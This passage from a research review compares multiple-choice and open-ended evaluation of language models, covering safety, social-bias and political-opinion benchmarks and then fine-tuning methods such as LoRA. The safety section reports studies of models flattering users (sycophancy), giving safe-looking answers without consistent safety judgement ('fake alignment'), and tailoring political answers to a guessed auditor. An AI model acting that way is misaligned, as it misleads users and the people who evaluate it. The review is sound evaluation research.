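Liu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of questions solved in all four formats among those solved in at least one. Full training raised this share from 15.8% to 21.3%, but the model still failed in some format on almost four in five of the questions it solved in at least one. A lucky guess on a true/false statement also counts as solving the question, so the measure probably understates the models' consistency.

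The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of reasoning problems, full training raised accuracy on open questions from 23.4% to 24.6%, while training on multiple choice alone lowered it to 22.3%. Using a larger model helped more than training did. Without any fine-tuning, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of Liu and colleagues' questions in all four formats, compared with 19.6% for the fully trained GLM4-9B. Full training raised GLM4-32B's share to 31.1%.

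## Do closed formats measure safety, bias and opinions correctly?

On a knowledge test, picking the right answer is at least part of what the tester wants to measure. Tests of safety, bias and opinion are usually meant to predict behaviour, such as what a model will write when someone asks for risky advice or brings up a political dispute. Choosing the acceptable option shows that the model can recognise it, but the model may still write something worse when there is no list. A model may also write acceptable answers but choose badly from a list, because free text doesn't present it with the bad options.

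### The same items in both formats

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 items in both formats. Each model answered every item twice in each format, once directly and once through a four-call setup, for a total of 4,400 scored answers. In the four-call setup, the model answered the whole question in three separate calls and combined the results in a fourth. Direct answering and the four-call setup gave similar scores overall, so the table pools them.

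| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

Removing the options lowered MMLU scores by 9 points, and scores on other tests of knowledge also fell. Blind guessing could account for about 6 of the 9 points. Scores rose on the two tests of social behaviour, BBQ and a set of sycophancy items. Each BBQ item describes two people from different social groups and asks a question that invites a stereotype. The passage contains the answer in some items, and in the others the right answer is "unknown". The sycophancy items are opinion questions that put social pressure on the model, for example by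 including a user's strong opinion, and a model passes if it does not simply go along.

The size of the sycophancy gap depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

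GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, and Opus was the least sycophantic in open generation. With 70 items, each score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so this change in first place is less certain than the large score increases for Opus and Mistral. Gringras suggests that listing the sycophantic answer as an option may make a model more likely to choose it, but did not test this. Free text may also let a model avoid taking a side.

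These gaps can't be attributed to the format alone, because the two formats had different graders. A program extracted the chosen option in multiple choice, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open answers. If the judge passed answers that an answer key would fail, the open score would be higher even if the tested model behaved the same way in both formats.

About four-fifths of the gap between formats on BBQ came from the 28 items whose passage contains the answer. The models scored 91.1% on these items in multiple choice and 99.3% in open answers. "Unknown" is a wrong choice here, so a model can lose marks for being too cautious as well as for being prejudiced. In a small follow-up, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had to commit to an answer in writing. The judge rated 12 of 20 replies safe, compared with all 20 of the ordinary open answers to the same items and 15 of 20 in multiple choice. Gringras picked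 these cases because of their earlier results, so the rates are not typical, but they suggest that the freedom to hedge raises open scores. An audit by a language model found no lenient grades among 30 open BBQ answers, though Gringras acknowledges that a blind regrade by people would be a stronger check.

A finished product can also change the answer format. In Gringras's main experiment, one setup had a model split each task into parts, answer them in separate calls, and combine the results in a final call. Splitting usually removed the answer options from the parts, although the final call still had to choose one. Safety scores across four benchmarks fell by 7.3 points on average. On 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options to the separate calls recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. A safety score from a direct multiple-choice test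 may not apply to a system that splits up the question.

### Two early studies that seem to disagree

Two papers from 2023 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether multiple-choice results predict how safely a model writes. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) wrote 75 safety questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form and gave them to 14 models. On average, 95% of the open-ended answers were safe, but the models passed 51% of the multiple-choice questions. Baichuan2-13B scored 100% on the open-ended questions and 45% on the multiple-choice ones.

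Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) introduced *SafetyBench*, a benchmark of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. To test whether it predicts what models write, they turned 70 difficult questions into ordinary requests and judged six models' replies by hand. The correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and the share of safe replies was 0.91.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues' data show a large gap between formats as well as a high correlation. Their six models averaged 52% on multiple-choice questions and 82% on open-ended ones. GPT-4 scored 13 points higher on the open-ended questions, and Baichuan-13B scored 53 points higher. The correlation in Wang and colleagues' data works out to 0.46, partly because every open-ended score was between 85% and 100%, which leaves little variation to explain. With so few models, neither correlation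 is precise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.38 to 0.99 for Zhang and colleagues' six models and from about −0.09 to 0.80 for Wang and colleagues' 14.

Both studies also made choices that widened the gap. Wang and colleagues passed a model on a multiple-choice question only if it chose correctly under every ordering of the options, so a model that always picked A would score zero even if its open-ended answers were safe. On 100 science questions used as a control, the models averaged 76% in multiple choice and 82% in open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could handle the multiple-choice format, but they describe the strict rule only for the safety questions. Zhang and colleagues selected questions that at least one of the six models had answered wrongly, which lowers the multiple-choice scores in particular.

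The two papers explain the gap differently. Wang and colleagues argue that safety training had taught the models a style of reply without a general understanding of what is safe. They fine-tuned two models to write the safe options as open answers. Both then gave safe open answers every time, but the training evidently did little for their multiple-choice scores, which rose only from 17% to 29% for one model and fell from 11% to 7% for the other.

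Zhang and colleagues observed that models writing freely tend to avoid the unsafe content found in multiple-choice options. One of their questions asks how to stop food from drying out in a microwave and lists several actions. Without the list, a model can recommend a damp paper towel and never show whether it would also approve of a dangerous suggestion. When the request included the list of actions but no answer options, the share of safe replies was close to multiple-choice accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99. Chatbot users ask open questions, which test what advice a model volunteers, but they also propose actions themselves, which tests whether the model rejects bad ideas.

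To determine how well results in one format predict results in the other, researchers would need to give many models the same questions, score every multiple-choice item under one rule for option order, and use open requests hard enough to show differences between the models.

*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models that refuse an open request behave less safely when they must choose from fixed options.

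### Social bias in choices and in stories

BBQ's multiple-choice questions draw attention to the possible stereotype. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turns BBQ's items into story openings that don't ask about it. In one, a man and a woman have both left graduate school. One mentioned plans to marry and adopt children, and the other mentioned a new opportunity working for an uncle. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 reads the continuation to determine who did what. Each opening appears twice, with the two people in opposite orders, so a model that always matches "one" to the person named first does not count as biased.

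All ten models followed the stereotype more often than they reversed it, by 10 to 18 percentage points in English and 13 to 25 in Korean. Their bias scores on multiple-choice BBQ did not predict these results. The relationship was close to zero in English and slightly negative in Korean (p = 0.048). Language also affected how the models ranked, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showing the lowest bias in the English stories and the second-highest in the Korean ones.

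This is good evidence that a BBQ score can't replace a test of bias in fiction, but weaker evidence about the answer format itself, because the tasks also differ in other ways. "Unknown" is the right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question, whereas a story usually has to identify its characters eventually.

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) compared more similar tasks. They gave three small models 360 BBQ items as multiple choice, as statements to rate on an agreement scale, and as open questions. In one item, a girl finds her mathematics class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. The question asks who is bad at mathematics, and BBQ's answer is the boy. Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from the list and strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at mathematics, but answered the open question with "The boy".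 Mistral 7B chose the boy from the list, but wrote in its open answer that the passage did not directly say so.

Across the whole set, the models' ranking by measured bias sometimes reversed when the format changed. Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute this partly to refusals, which are possible in free text. Refusals affect BBQ's bias score because, when the passage contains the answer, the score ignores every "unknown" response. It runs from −100% if all the remaining answers go against the stereotype to +100% if they all follow it. A model that answers 100 questions and follows the stereotype in 80 scores +60%. A model that declines 90 questions and follows the stereotype in 8 of the other 10 also scores +60%, although it gives a tenth as many stereotyped answers.

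### Questionnaires on values and politics

Questions about opinions have no correct answer, so the format influences the result even more. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. Their answers place them on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale.

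Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers. Without such a prompt, none of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested reliably picked one. The best, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a usable answer to 76% of the propositions, and four models gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 presented arguments for both sides, and 6 were refusals to answer. A forced choice therefore turns many balanced replies into support for one side.

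To compare multiple choice with free text, Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each proposition, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in its writing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition. The open prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, so these changes do not come from letting them stay neutral.

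Röttger and colleagues report that the written answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But every switch was from agreement to disagreement, so the political direction of each switch depends on how the proposition was worded. Rejecting a left-wing statement counts as a move to the right, even if the model would also reject the opposite statement. Acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, could instead explain the switches. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in language models as a reason to collect open answers alongside a five-point agreement scale.

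Rewording the prompt also changed models' answers in free text, though less often than in multiple choice. Across different wordings, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of 62 propositions in multiple choice and 13 in free text. Mistral did so with 14 and 10. In multiple choice, asking for GPT-3.5's "thoughts" instead of its "view" reversed its answer on whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral.

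*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as the only practical method for an experiment with millions of responses, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this. Both models they tested stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the political compass under all ten multiple-choice wordings, but their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. A questionnaire may therefore reveal a model's broad tendency, but small differences between two models' positions mean little.

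Even a broad political tendency may depend on the questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested the same models on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and on real Swiss referendums, and found that their measured political bias differed between the two. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) analysed 30,990 responses from six models and argues that the scores partly reflect the model's guess about who is asking. Both problems would remain if the models answered the same questions in free text.

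Röttger and colleagues recommend testing the kind of request that prompted the concern and limiting any conclusion to that setting. *IssueBench* (2025) does this for writing assistance. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates drawn from real users' requests to make about 2.5 million prompts. It measures whether a model consistently favours one side of an issue in what it writes.

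### Turning written replies back into options

To compare free answers with a questionnaire, someone has to assign each reply to an option. This can be accurate when the categories are simple. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the written pieces into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched people's on 199 of 200. Five-point scales and long lists of options require finer distinctions. Stroligo and colleagues found that simple pattern matching can work well if the reply repeats an option's wording. But an essay may never repeat that wording. The categories must also include neutral replies and refusals, or the classifier will reintroduce the forced choice.

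*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of obtaining a closed answer, using 32 million simulated responses to four political surveys. It checked the simulated responses against the answers of the particular people they were meant to predict. Restricting the model's output to the valid options gave the best predictions on the three surveys about voting. Letting the model write first and then classify its own text came fairly close on those surveys, and did better on the fourth, about social change. Both methods were clearly better than first-token scoring on the voting surveys.

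Restricted output and classified text were also about equally stable. When Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options or replaced their text with letters, the larger models' answers agreed with one another at κ = 0.74 for restricted output and 0.76 for classified text, versus 0.27 for first-token scoring. Restricting the output is therefore reasonable for simulating a survey whose respondents also had to choose from a list. But the chosen option may not match what the model would write to a user who asked about the same issue.

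## How are parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods compared when the answer is a label?

Papers on parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) typically train one base model with several methods, test each version on the same label-prediction tasks, and rank the methods by accuracy. The differences in accuracy are often smaller than a percentage point, so they are easy to misread.

### What each method trains

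LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. In place of W, the layer then uses

W + (α/r) BA.

W is a d_out × d_in matrix, B is d_out × r, and A is r × d_in. The rank r is small, and the constant α sets the scale of the update. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

For a d_in × d_out weight matrix, LoRA at rank r trains r(d_in + d_out) weights. For a 1024 × 1024 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, about 3% of the 1,048,576 that full fine-tuning would update. After training, developers can add the update to the original weights, so the finished model runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

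An adapter is a small trainable network inside the frozen model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Adapters*, describe two versions. A series adapter takes a layer's output H and replaces it with

H + f(H W_down) W_up,

where W_down compresses each vector, f is a non-linear function and W_up restores the original size. A parallel adapter computes the correction from the layer's input instead. Because of f, developers cannot merge an adapter into the existing weights as they can with LoRA.

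Soft prompts are trainable vectors that act like extra tokens but need not correspond to any word. Prompt tuning places them before the input, and P-tuning uses a small additional network to produce them. In every layer, the model's attention mechanism uses "keys" to calculate how relevant other tokens are to each token, then combines their "values" according to that relevance. Prefix tuning adds trainable keys and values to each layer that all the tokens can draw on.

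Some methods train even fewer weights. IA3 learns vectors that scale the keys, the values and some other internal signals. BitFit trains only the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. Layer-norm tuning trains only the layers that keep the model's internal signals in a stable range.

| Method | Trained weights in a model of width 1024 |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1,048,576 per square matrix |
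| LoRA, rank 16 | 32,768 per square matrix |
| Adapter, compressing to 16 dimensions | 32,768 per adapter, without biases |
| Prefix tuning, 10 positions | 20,480 per layer |
| Prompt tuning, 10 positions | 10,240 in total |
| Layer-norm tuning | 2,048 per normalisation layer with a scale and a shift |
| BitFit | 1,024 per bias vector |
| IA3 | 1,024 per key or value vector |

In *PEFT-FACTORY*, Belanec, Srba and Bielikova (2025) offer 19 fine-tuning methods in one software package, partly because new methods are often hard to reproduce or compare. They note that most people use LoRA or one of its variants, even though other methods may work better.

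### From a label to a training target

QQP, a GLUE dataset, contains pairs of questions labeled as duplicate or not. A model with a classification head learns to predict a class index, such as 1 for "duplicate", while a generative model receives both questions in a prompt and learns to generate the word "duplicate". Belanec and colleagues convert GLUE and SuperGLUE to this generative format, with an optional instruction before each input.

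The classification head and the generator are both trained to minimise −log P(correct answer), but the head divides the probability between two classes, while the generator divides it among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose the correct answer is "duplicate", and a generator gives "duplicate" a probability of 0.12, "different" 0.04, and all other tokens 0.84. Comparing the two label words would already give the right answer, but the generator's loss is −ln 0.12 = 2.12, whereas a loss that counted only those two words would be −ln 0.75 = 0.29. Some of the training therefore teaches the generator to use the label words rather than to compare questions.

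Alderete and colleagues explain that what the weights have to learn depends on whether a new head predicts the label or the model generates it. A new head can learn the boundary between the classes, so the rest of the model only has to keep their representations distinct. Generating the label adds no new layer, so fine-tuning has to change the model's internal state until the existing output layer produces the right word.

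With few training examples, predicting a label word can work better than training a new classification head. Schick and Schütze (2021) found this when fine-tuning all of a model's parameters, and the advantage shrank as the number of training examples grew.

A closed-ended test can also look open-ended when the model has to generate its answer as text. Belanec and colleagues list PIQA, HellaSwag and MMLU among their text-generation datasets, although every correct answer comes from a fixed list of options.

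### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Early PEFT papers relied heavily on GLUE and, later, SuperGLUE. The paper that introduced LoRA tested it on GLUE and on GPT-3. According to Alderete and colleagues, the paper reported that LoRA at ranks 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning of GPT-3 with 10,000 times fewer trainable weights.

GLUE is still used to compare these methods. *DT-LoRA* (2026) fine-tunes DeBERTaV3-base, an encoder, separately on eight GLUE tasks and averages the scores from three random seeds. The metric for most tasks is accuracy. CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, uses the Matthews correlation, which is zero for a model that always gives the same label.

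The scores come from GLUE's development sets, some of which are very small. The set for RTE, an inference task, has 277 items, so a single answer changes the score by 0.36 points, and an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The set for MRPC, a paraphrase task, has 408 items. Using three seeds reduces the randomness from training but not the error from having so few items. The training randomness can also be large. Alderete and colleagues cite a study in which BERT-Large's scores on small GLUE tasks had standard deviations of 6 to 10 points across seeds.

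Other GLUE tasks leave little room for improvement. *SAMoRA* (2026) compares methods on seven tasks, and on four of them LoRA and a variant called MTL-LoRA differ by less than 0.3 points. MTL-LoRA's average lead of 0.8 points comes almost entirely from the other three. LoRA already scores 96% or higher on two of the seven tasks. At 96%, correcting a tenth of the remaining errors would add only 0.4 points, and some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

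### The eight-dataset commonsense suite

For generative models, Hu and colleagues combined the training sets of eight datasets into Commonsense170K, a collection of about 170,000 questions, and tested each fine-tuned model on all eight test sets. Researchers still use this setup, which *From What Is Used to What Is Missing* (2026) calls "the standard multi-task protocol".

| Dataset | Training questions | Test questions | Allowed answers |
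|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 9,400 | 3,270 | true, false |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 16,100 | 1,838 | solution1, solution2 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33,400 | 1,954 | answer1 to answer3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 39,900 | 10,042 | ending1 to ending4 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 63,200 | 1,267 | option1, option2 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 2,300 | 2,376 | usually answer1 to answer4 |
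| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,100 | 1,172 | usually answer1 to answer4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 5,000 | 500 | answer1 to answer4 |

(The sizes are from *DT-LoRA*. Hu and colleagues' own table gives PIQA 1,830 test questions and appears to swap the two ARC training sets.)

Each prompt states the task, gives the question and its options, and usually ends with the permitted answers. For example, an ARC-Challenge item in *Fed LLM*, a reposted copy of the data, begins "Please choose the correct answer to the question:" and asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands to warm them. Answer1 is dry palms, and the other three are wet, oily and lotion-covered palms. The last line is "Answer format: answer1/answer2/answer3/answer4", and the training target is "the correct answer is answer1".

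*ChainDoRA* (2026) averages the loss over the response tokens and ignores the prompt tokens. Each target response consists of the words "the correct answer is" followed by an identifier, and only the identifier depends on the question. A model quickly learns to produce the fixed words, so nearly all the remaining training signal comes from the identifier.

At test time, the model writes its answer and a program extracts the label. *ChainDoRA* lets the model write up to 32 tokens and uses beam search, which keeps four promising continuations at each step instead of one. The program takes the first valid identifier in the reply as the answer and counts a reply without one as wrong. For the item about George, it would therefore mark "dry palms" wrong and "answer1 or answer2" correct.

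The procedure varies between papers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, also use four beams and pattern matching, except on BoolQ, where they compare the probabilities of the two answers because some of their combined models favoured the more common answer when generating text. *ChainDoRA* trains on only about 15,000 of the 170,000 questions and doesn't test on HellaSwag, so its averages are not comparable with those from the full suite.

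The suite also changes what BoolQ measures, because Hu and colleagues' template leaves out the passage that accompanies each question in SuperGLUE. Without the passage, the model must rely on what it learned in training or guess. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes" ("true" in the template), and the four fine-tuned versions of GPT-J scored between 62.1% and 63.1%, so they may have learned little more than to answer "true".

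### What the first comparison found

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with four methods. The table shows average accuracy over the eight datasets, where blind guessing would give about 35%.

| Base model | Prefix tuning | Series adapter | Parallel adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz 7B | 44.7% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J 6B | 58.5% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 50.2% |
| LLaMA 7B | 64.6% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
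| LLaMA 13B | 68.4% | 79.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% |

The best method depended on the base model. LoRA came first on two models and last on GPT-J, almost 9 points behind the adapters. This may be because Hu and colleagues chose the placement and size of each method's trainable parts using LLaMA 7B on mathematics problems, then kept those settings for every model. The ranking might change if each method were tuned for each model.

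LLaMA 13B with a parallel adapter also beat ChatGPT, which scored 77.0%. But ChatGPT answered without training on these datasets, while the fine-tuned models were trained on all eight training sets. Hu and colleagues point this out and conclude that a small model can outperform a larger one when it is trained on data like the test data.

Such training can also teach a model to exploit patterns in the options. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on HellaSwag's options without the questions, and it reached 87%. LLaMA 7B with LoRA, which saw the whole question, scored 78.1%. One fine-tuning method may therefore score higher than another on HellaSwag because it is better at learning these patterns, rather than because it improves commonsense reasoning more.

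### Small leads and uneven averages

More recent papers often report small improvements on this suite. *LoRA-DA* (2025) averages 84.3% with LLaMA 2 7B, 0.3 points above the previous best method. The average gives every dataset equal weight, so OpenBookQA's 500 questions count as much as HellaSwag's 10,042. Twelve more correct answers on OpenBookQA would raise the average by 0.3 points.

For a model that averages about 85%, the standard error of the eight-dataset average is roughly 0.34 points. A lead of 0.3 points would be statistically significant only if the two models' scores on individual questions had a correlation above about 0.9. Models fine-tuned from the same base on the same data may agree closely, but readers can't judge this unless papers report the correlation.

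A large lead in average score can come mostly from one dataset. In *One Rate Is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a LoRA variant that averages 87.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 85.7% for ordinary LoRA. Three-quarters of this lead comes from BoolQ, where the variant scored 74.3%. LoRA scored 64.3%, which is close to the score for always answering "true". Another variant, rsLoRA, has the same number of trainable weights as LoRA and mainly changes how the update is scaled. It scored 73.8% on BoolQ, so a shortage of trainable weights probably did not cause LoRA's low score. With LLaMA 2 7B, more than 60% of the new variant's 3.5-point lead comes from OpenBookQA.

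Training settings matter too: in the same paper, changing only the learning rate moved LoRA's average with LLaMA 2 7B between 61.1% and 77.6%.

Some papers also reuse scores from earlier work. *FlexLoRA* (2026) takes its full fine-tuning results from a 2024 paper. *MoEGen* (2026) reports LoRA scores that match the Llama 3 8B results in *One Rate Is Not Enough* to a tenth of a point on all eight datasets, which suggests that at least one of the two papers did not run this baseline itself. Reusing scores saves computation, but the new and old methods may then also differ in software, training settings or answer extraction. Belanec and colleagues warn that such comparisons can be unfair.

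### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Alderete and colleagues review several broader comparisons. Ding and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 tasks with T5-base, which writes all its answers as text, including labels. LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. With so many tasks, a few small or unusual test sets influence the average much less than they would in an eight-dataset suite. However, the average does not show how much worse LoRA would perform on a particular task.

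Chen and colleagues (2022) found that earlier studies reporting that PEFT methods performed as well as full fine-tuning had used the same data to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score, and had rarely tested whether differences were significant. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick a checkpoint that was lucky on those questions. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, or about 3 points on a test as small as RTE. Real checkpoints from one training run share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

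Choosing checkpoints on the same data used to report results inflates the scores of both LoRA and full fine-tuning, especially when scores vary a lot or researchers try many checkpoints. Chen and colleagues chose checkpoints on separate data and trained each model with 10 to 20 seeds. In their results, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

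The two studies chose their tasks differently but found gaps of roughly similar size. A developer who wants to store many fine-tuned versions of one model may accept a loss of one or two points, but that loss is larger than many of the differences between LoRA variants that later papers present as progress.

Checkpoint selection remains a concern for the current suites, because GLUE scores usually come from development sets and some of the commonsense test sets are also validation sets. *ChainDoRA* avoids this problem by holding out 120 training examples for choosing a checkpoint, though so few examples make the choice noisy. *LoRA-DA* avoids it by always using the last checkpoint.

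### Heads and generated labels under LoRA

Two other studies in the review kept LoRA and changed how the model gives its label. Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one version of LLaMA 2 7B with a classification head and another to write the label. The version with the head was 5 to 43 points more accurate, and it beat RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller encoder, by 0.90 to 2.67 points on four datasets.

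The first gap is too large to dismiss as noise, although its wide range suggests that generation failed badly on some datasets. The lead over RoBERTa-Large is weaker evidence. Alderete and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues reported the better of two versions of their model for each dataset and gave no results from several seeds. Li and colleagues also searched for good settings for their own model but did not describe how they trained the encoders.

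Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) compared classification heads with generated labels on patent classification, using 20 families of generative models. A head matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT when each patent had one label. Generated labels were competitive only when a patent could have several labels and the model had at least 100 million trainable weights. The head's advantage over generated labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.24 and 0.51).

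The models with a head also used LoRA at rank 8 or 16 and trained for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the data, while those that generated labels used rank 64 and trained for up to 5. Any difference in accuracy could therefore come from the longer training as easily as from the head. Results from both studies lean towards heads for ordinary classification, but neither study also varied the fine-tuning method, so they cannot show whether LoRA works better than full fine-tuning for either kind of target.

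### Why short labels suit these comparisons

A comparison of several methods, base models and seeds can require dozens of trained models, and the commonsense suite has 22,419 test questions for each model to answer, so fast automatic grading is especially useful. The length and style of the answers also can't affect the scores.

Short labels also give a model little information to learn. A choice between two options contains at most one bit, and a choice among four at most two. The correct answers in Commonsense170K total at most about 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. The rank-32 LoRA used in *ChainDoRA* for LLaMA 7B has 56.1 million trainable weights, more than 200 per bit. If only the answers count towards the loss, limited capacity is unlikely to reduce LoRA's accuracy on this suite. Longer targets contain more information per example and could reveal limits that labels do not.

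Methods with the same accuracy may also change the model in different ways. Alderete and colleagues cite Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025), who trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks until LoRA was nearly as accurate as full fine-tuning. LoRA still added strong new directions to the weight matrices, almost at right angles to the original ones. The researchers showed that these directions made the model forget some of what it had learned before, which a test that scores only the new labels cannot detect.

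## Do fine-tuning gains on label tasks carry over to tasks that require writing?

Fine-tuning gains on label tasks carry over only partly to tasks that require writing. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with seven methods on 27 datasets. One of these methods, LoRA, improved the model on all 20 label tasks but on only two of the five tasks in written mathematics and code. The other two datasets require a similarity score and a name from a passage, respectively.

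### Seven methods on 27 datasets

The experiment shows whether a method that works well for labels works equally well when the training data are written answers. Because each combination of method and dataset produced its own fine-tuned model, the results don't show whether training on labels harms a model's writing.

Belanec and colleagues used F1 for most label tasks and accuracy for mathematics. They scored code with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference program, including its syntax. The table averages their scores for the 20 label tasks and for the three code datasets. The PSCP score also takes costs into account.

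| Method | Trained weights | Label tasks | GSM8K | SVAMP | Code | PSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 59.5 | 79.2 | 56.7 | 28.5 | – |
| LoRA | 14,680,064 | 84.1 | 69.1 | 88.0 | 28.2 | 60.08 |
| Layer-norm tuning | 266,240 | 81.6 | 68.3 | 85.7 | 25.9 | 60.19 |
| IA3 | 196,608 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 85.3 | 24.8 | 55.62 |
| BitFit | 163,840 | 80.6 | 68.3 | 86.7 | 25.6 | 60.10 |
| P-tuning | 53,130,752 | 61.7 | 49.2 | 30.7 | 26.9 | 29.26 |
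| Prompt tuning | 409,600 | 52.2 | 73.6 | 55.7 | 27.7 | 29.49 |
| Prefix tuning | 34,177,536 | 42.4 | 37.8 | 85.7 | 17.3 | 33.18 |

LoRA's largest gains were on QQP, from 0.5 to 88.2, and WinoGrande, from 9.6 to 88.2. Its score on GSM8K's math problems fell from 79.2 to 69.1, a drop far too large to be sampling error with 1,319 test problems. Changes on the code datasets were small. APPS fell from 21.6 to 20.7 and Conala from 31.2 to 28.9, while CodeAlpacaPy rose from 32.7 to 35.0.

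SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems, is the large exception, with scores rising from 56.7 to 88.0. Its prompt asks for a single equation with parentheses and nothing else. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 79.2% of the GSM8K problems, where it could write out its steps, so its lower score on SVAMP's "simple math problems" is probably due to the strict answer format as well as the arithmetic. If so, much of the gain on SVAMP is similar to the gains on label tasks.

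Prompt tuning scored poorly on the label tasks but had the highest GSM8K score of any fine-tuned version. It probably changed the model least, since many of its other scores are also close to those of the model before fine-tuning.

Belanec and colleagues conclude that these methods learn a task's structure but reduce correctness in mathematics and code. The GSM8K result supports this for mathematics, but CodeBLEU scores can't support it for code because the metric doesn't run the programs and has the same weakness as other overlap metrics.

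### What the low starting scores mean

A model with no skill at WinoGrande could get an F1 of about 50% by guessing between "option1" and "option2". The untrained model scored only 9.6, so a lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. It may have written something other than the required label, or chosen the same label almost every time.

Which of these happened depends partly on how the F1 was calculated, and *PEFT-Bench* does not specify this. One version counts only one class, such as "duplicate" in QQP. A model that always answers "not_duplicate" then scores zero, although it is right on most pairs, because QQP contains more non-duplicates than duplicates. Another version, macro F1, averages the F1 of every class. If a two-class test has a share *s* of items in one class, a model that always chooses that class gets

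macro F1 = s / (1 + s),

or 33% when the classes are equally common. A macro F1 near zero would mean that the model hardly ever produced a correct label of either kind, most likely because it rarely wrote a valid one.

The available evidence on this point conflicts. In their demonstration of PEFT-FACTORY, the software behind the benchmark, Belanec and colleagues report "Macro F1" scores of 0.8 and 3.6 on WSC, a two-class test of pronoun reference. A model that always picked one valid class would have a higher macro F1. But *PEFT-Bench* attributes most of its own zero scores to models that predict a single class, and such models can score zero only if F1 is calculated for one class instead of averaged over both.

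When F1 is computed for only one class, a model can have a very low F1 even though its accuracy is about what guessing would give. Suppose 50 of 100 WinoGrande items have "option1" as the answer, and a model gives that answer only five times, three of them correctly. Its F1 for "option1" is 2 × 3 / (5 + 50) = 11%, but its accuracy is 51%, because it also gets 48 of the other 95 items right. Training that raises the F1 from 11% to 88% might then raise accuracy from 51% to about 88%, a real but much smaller gain.

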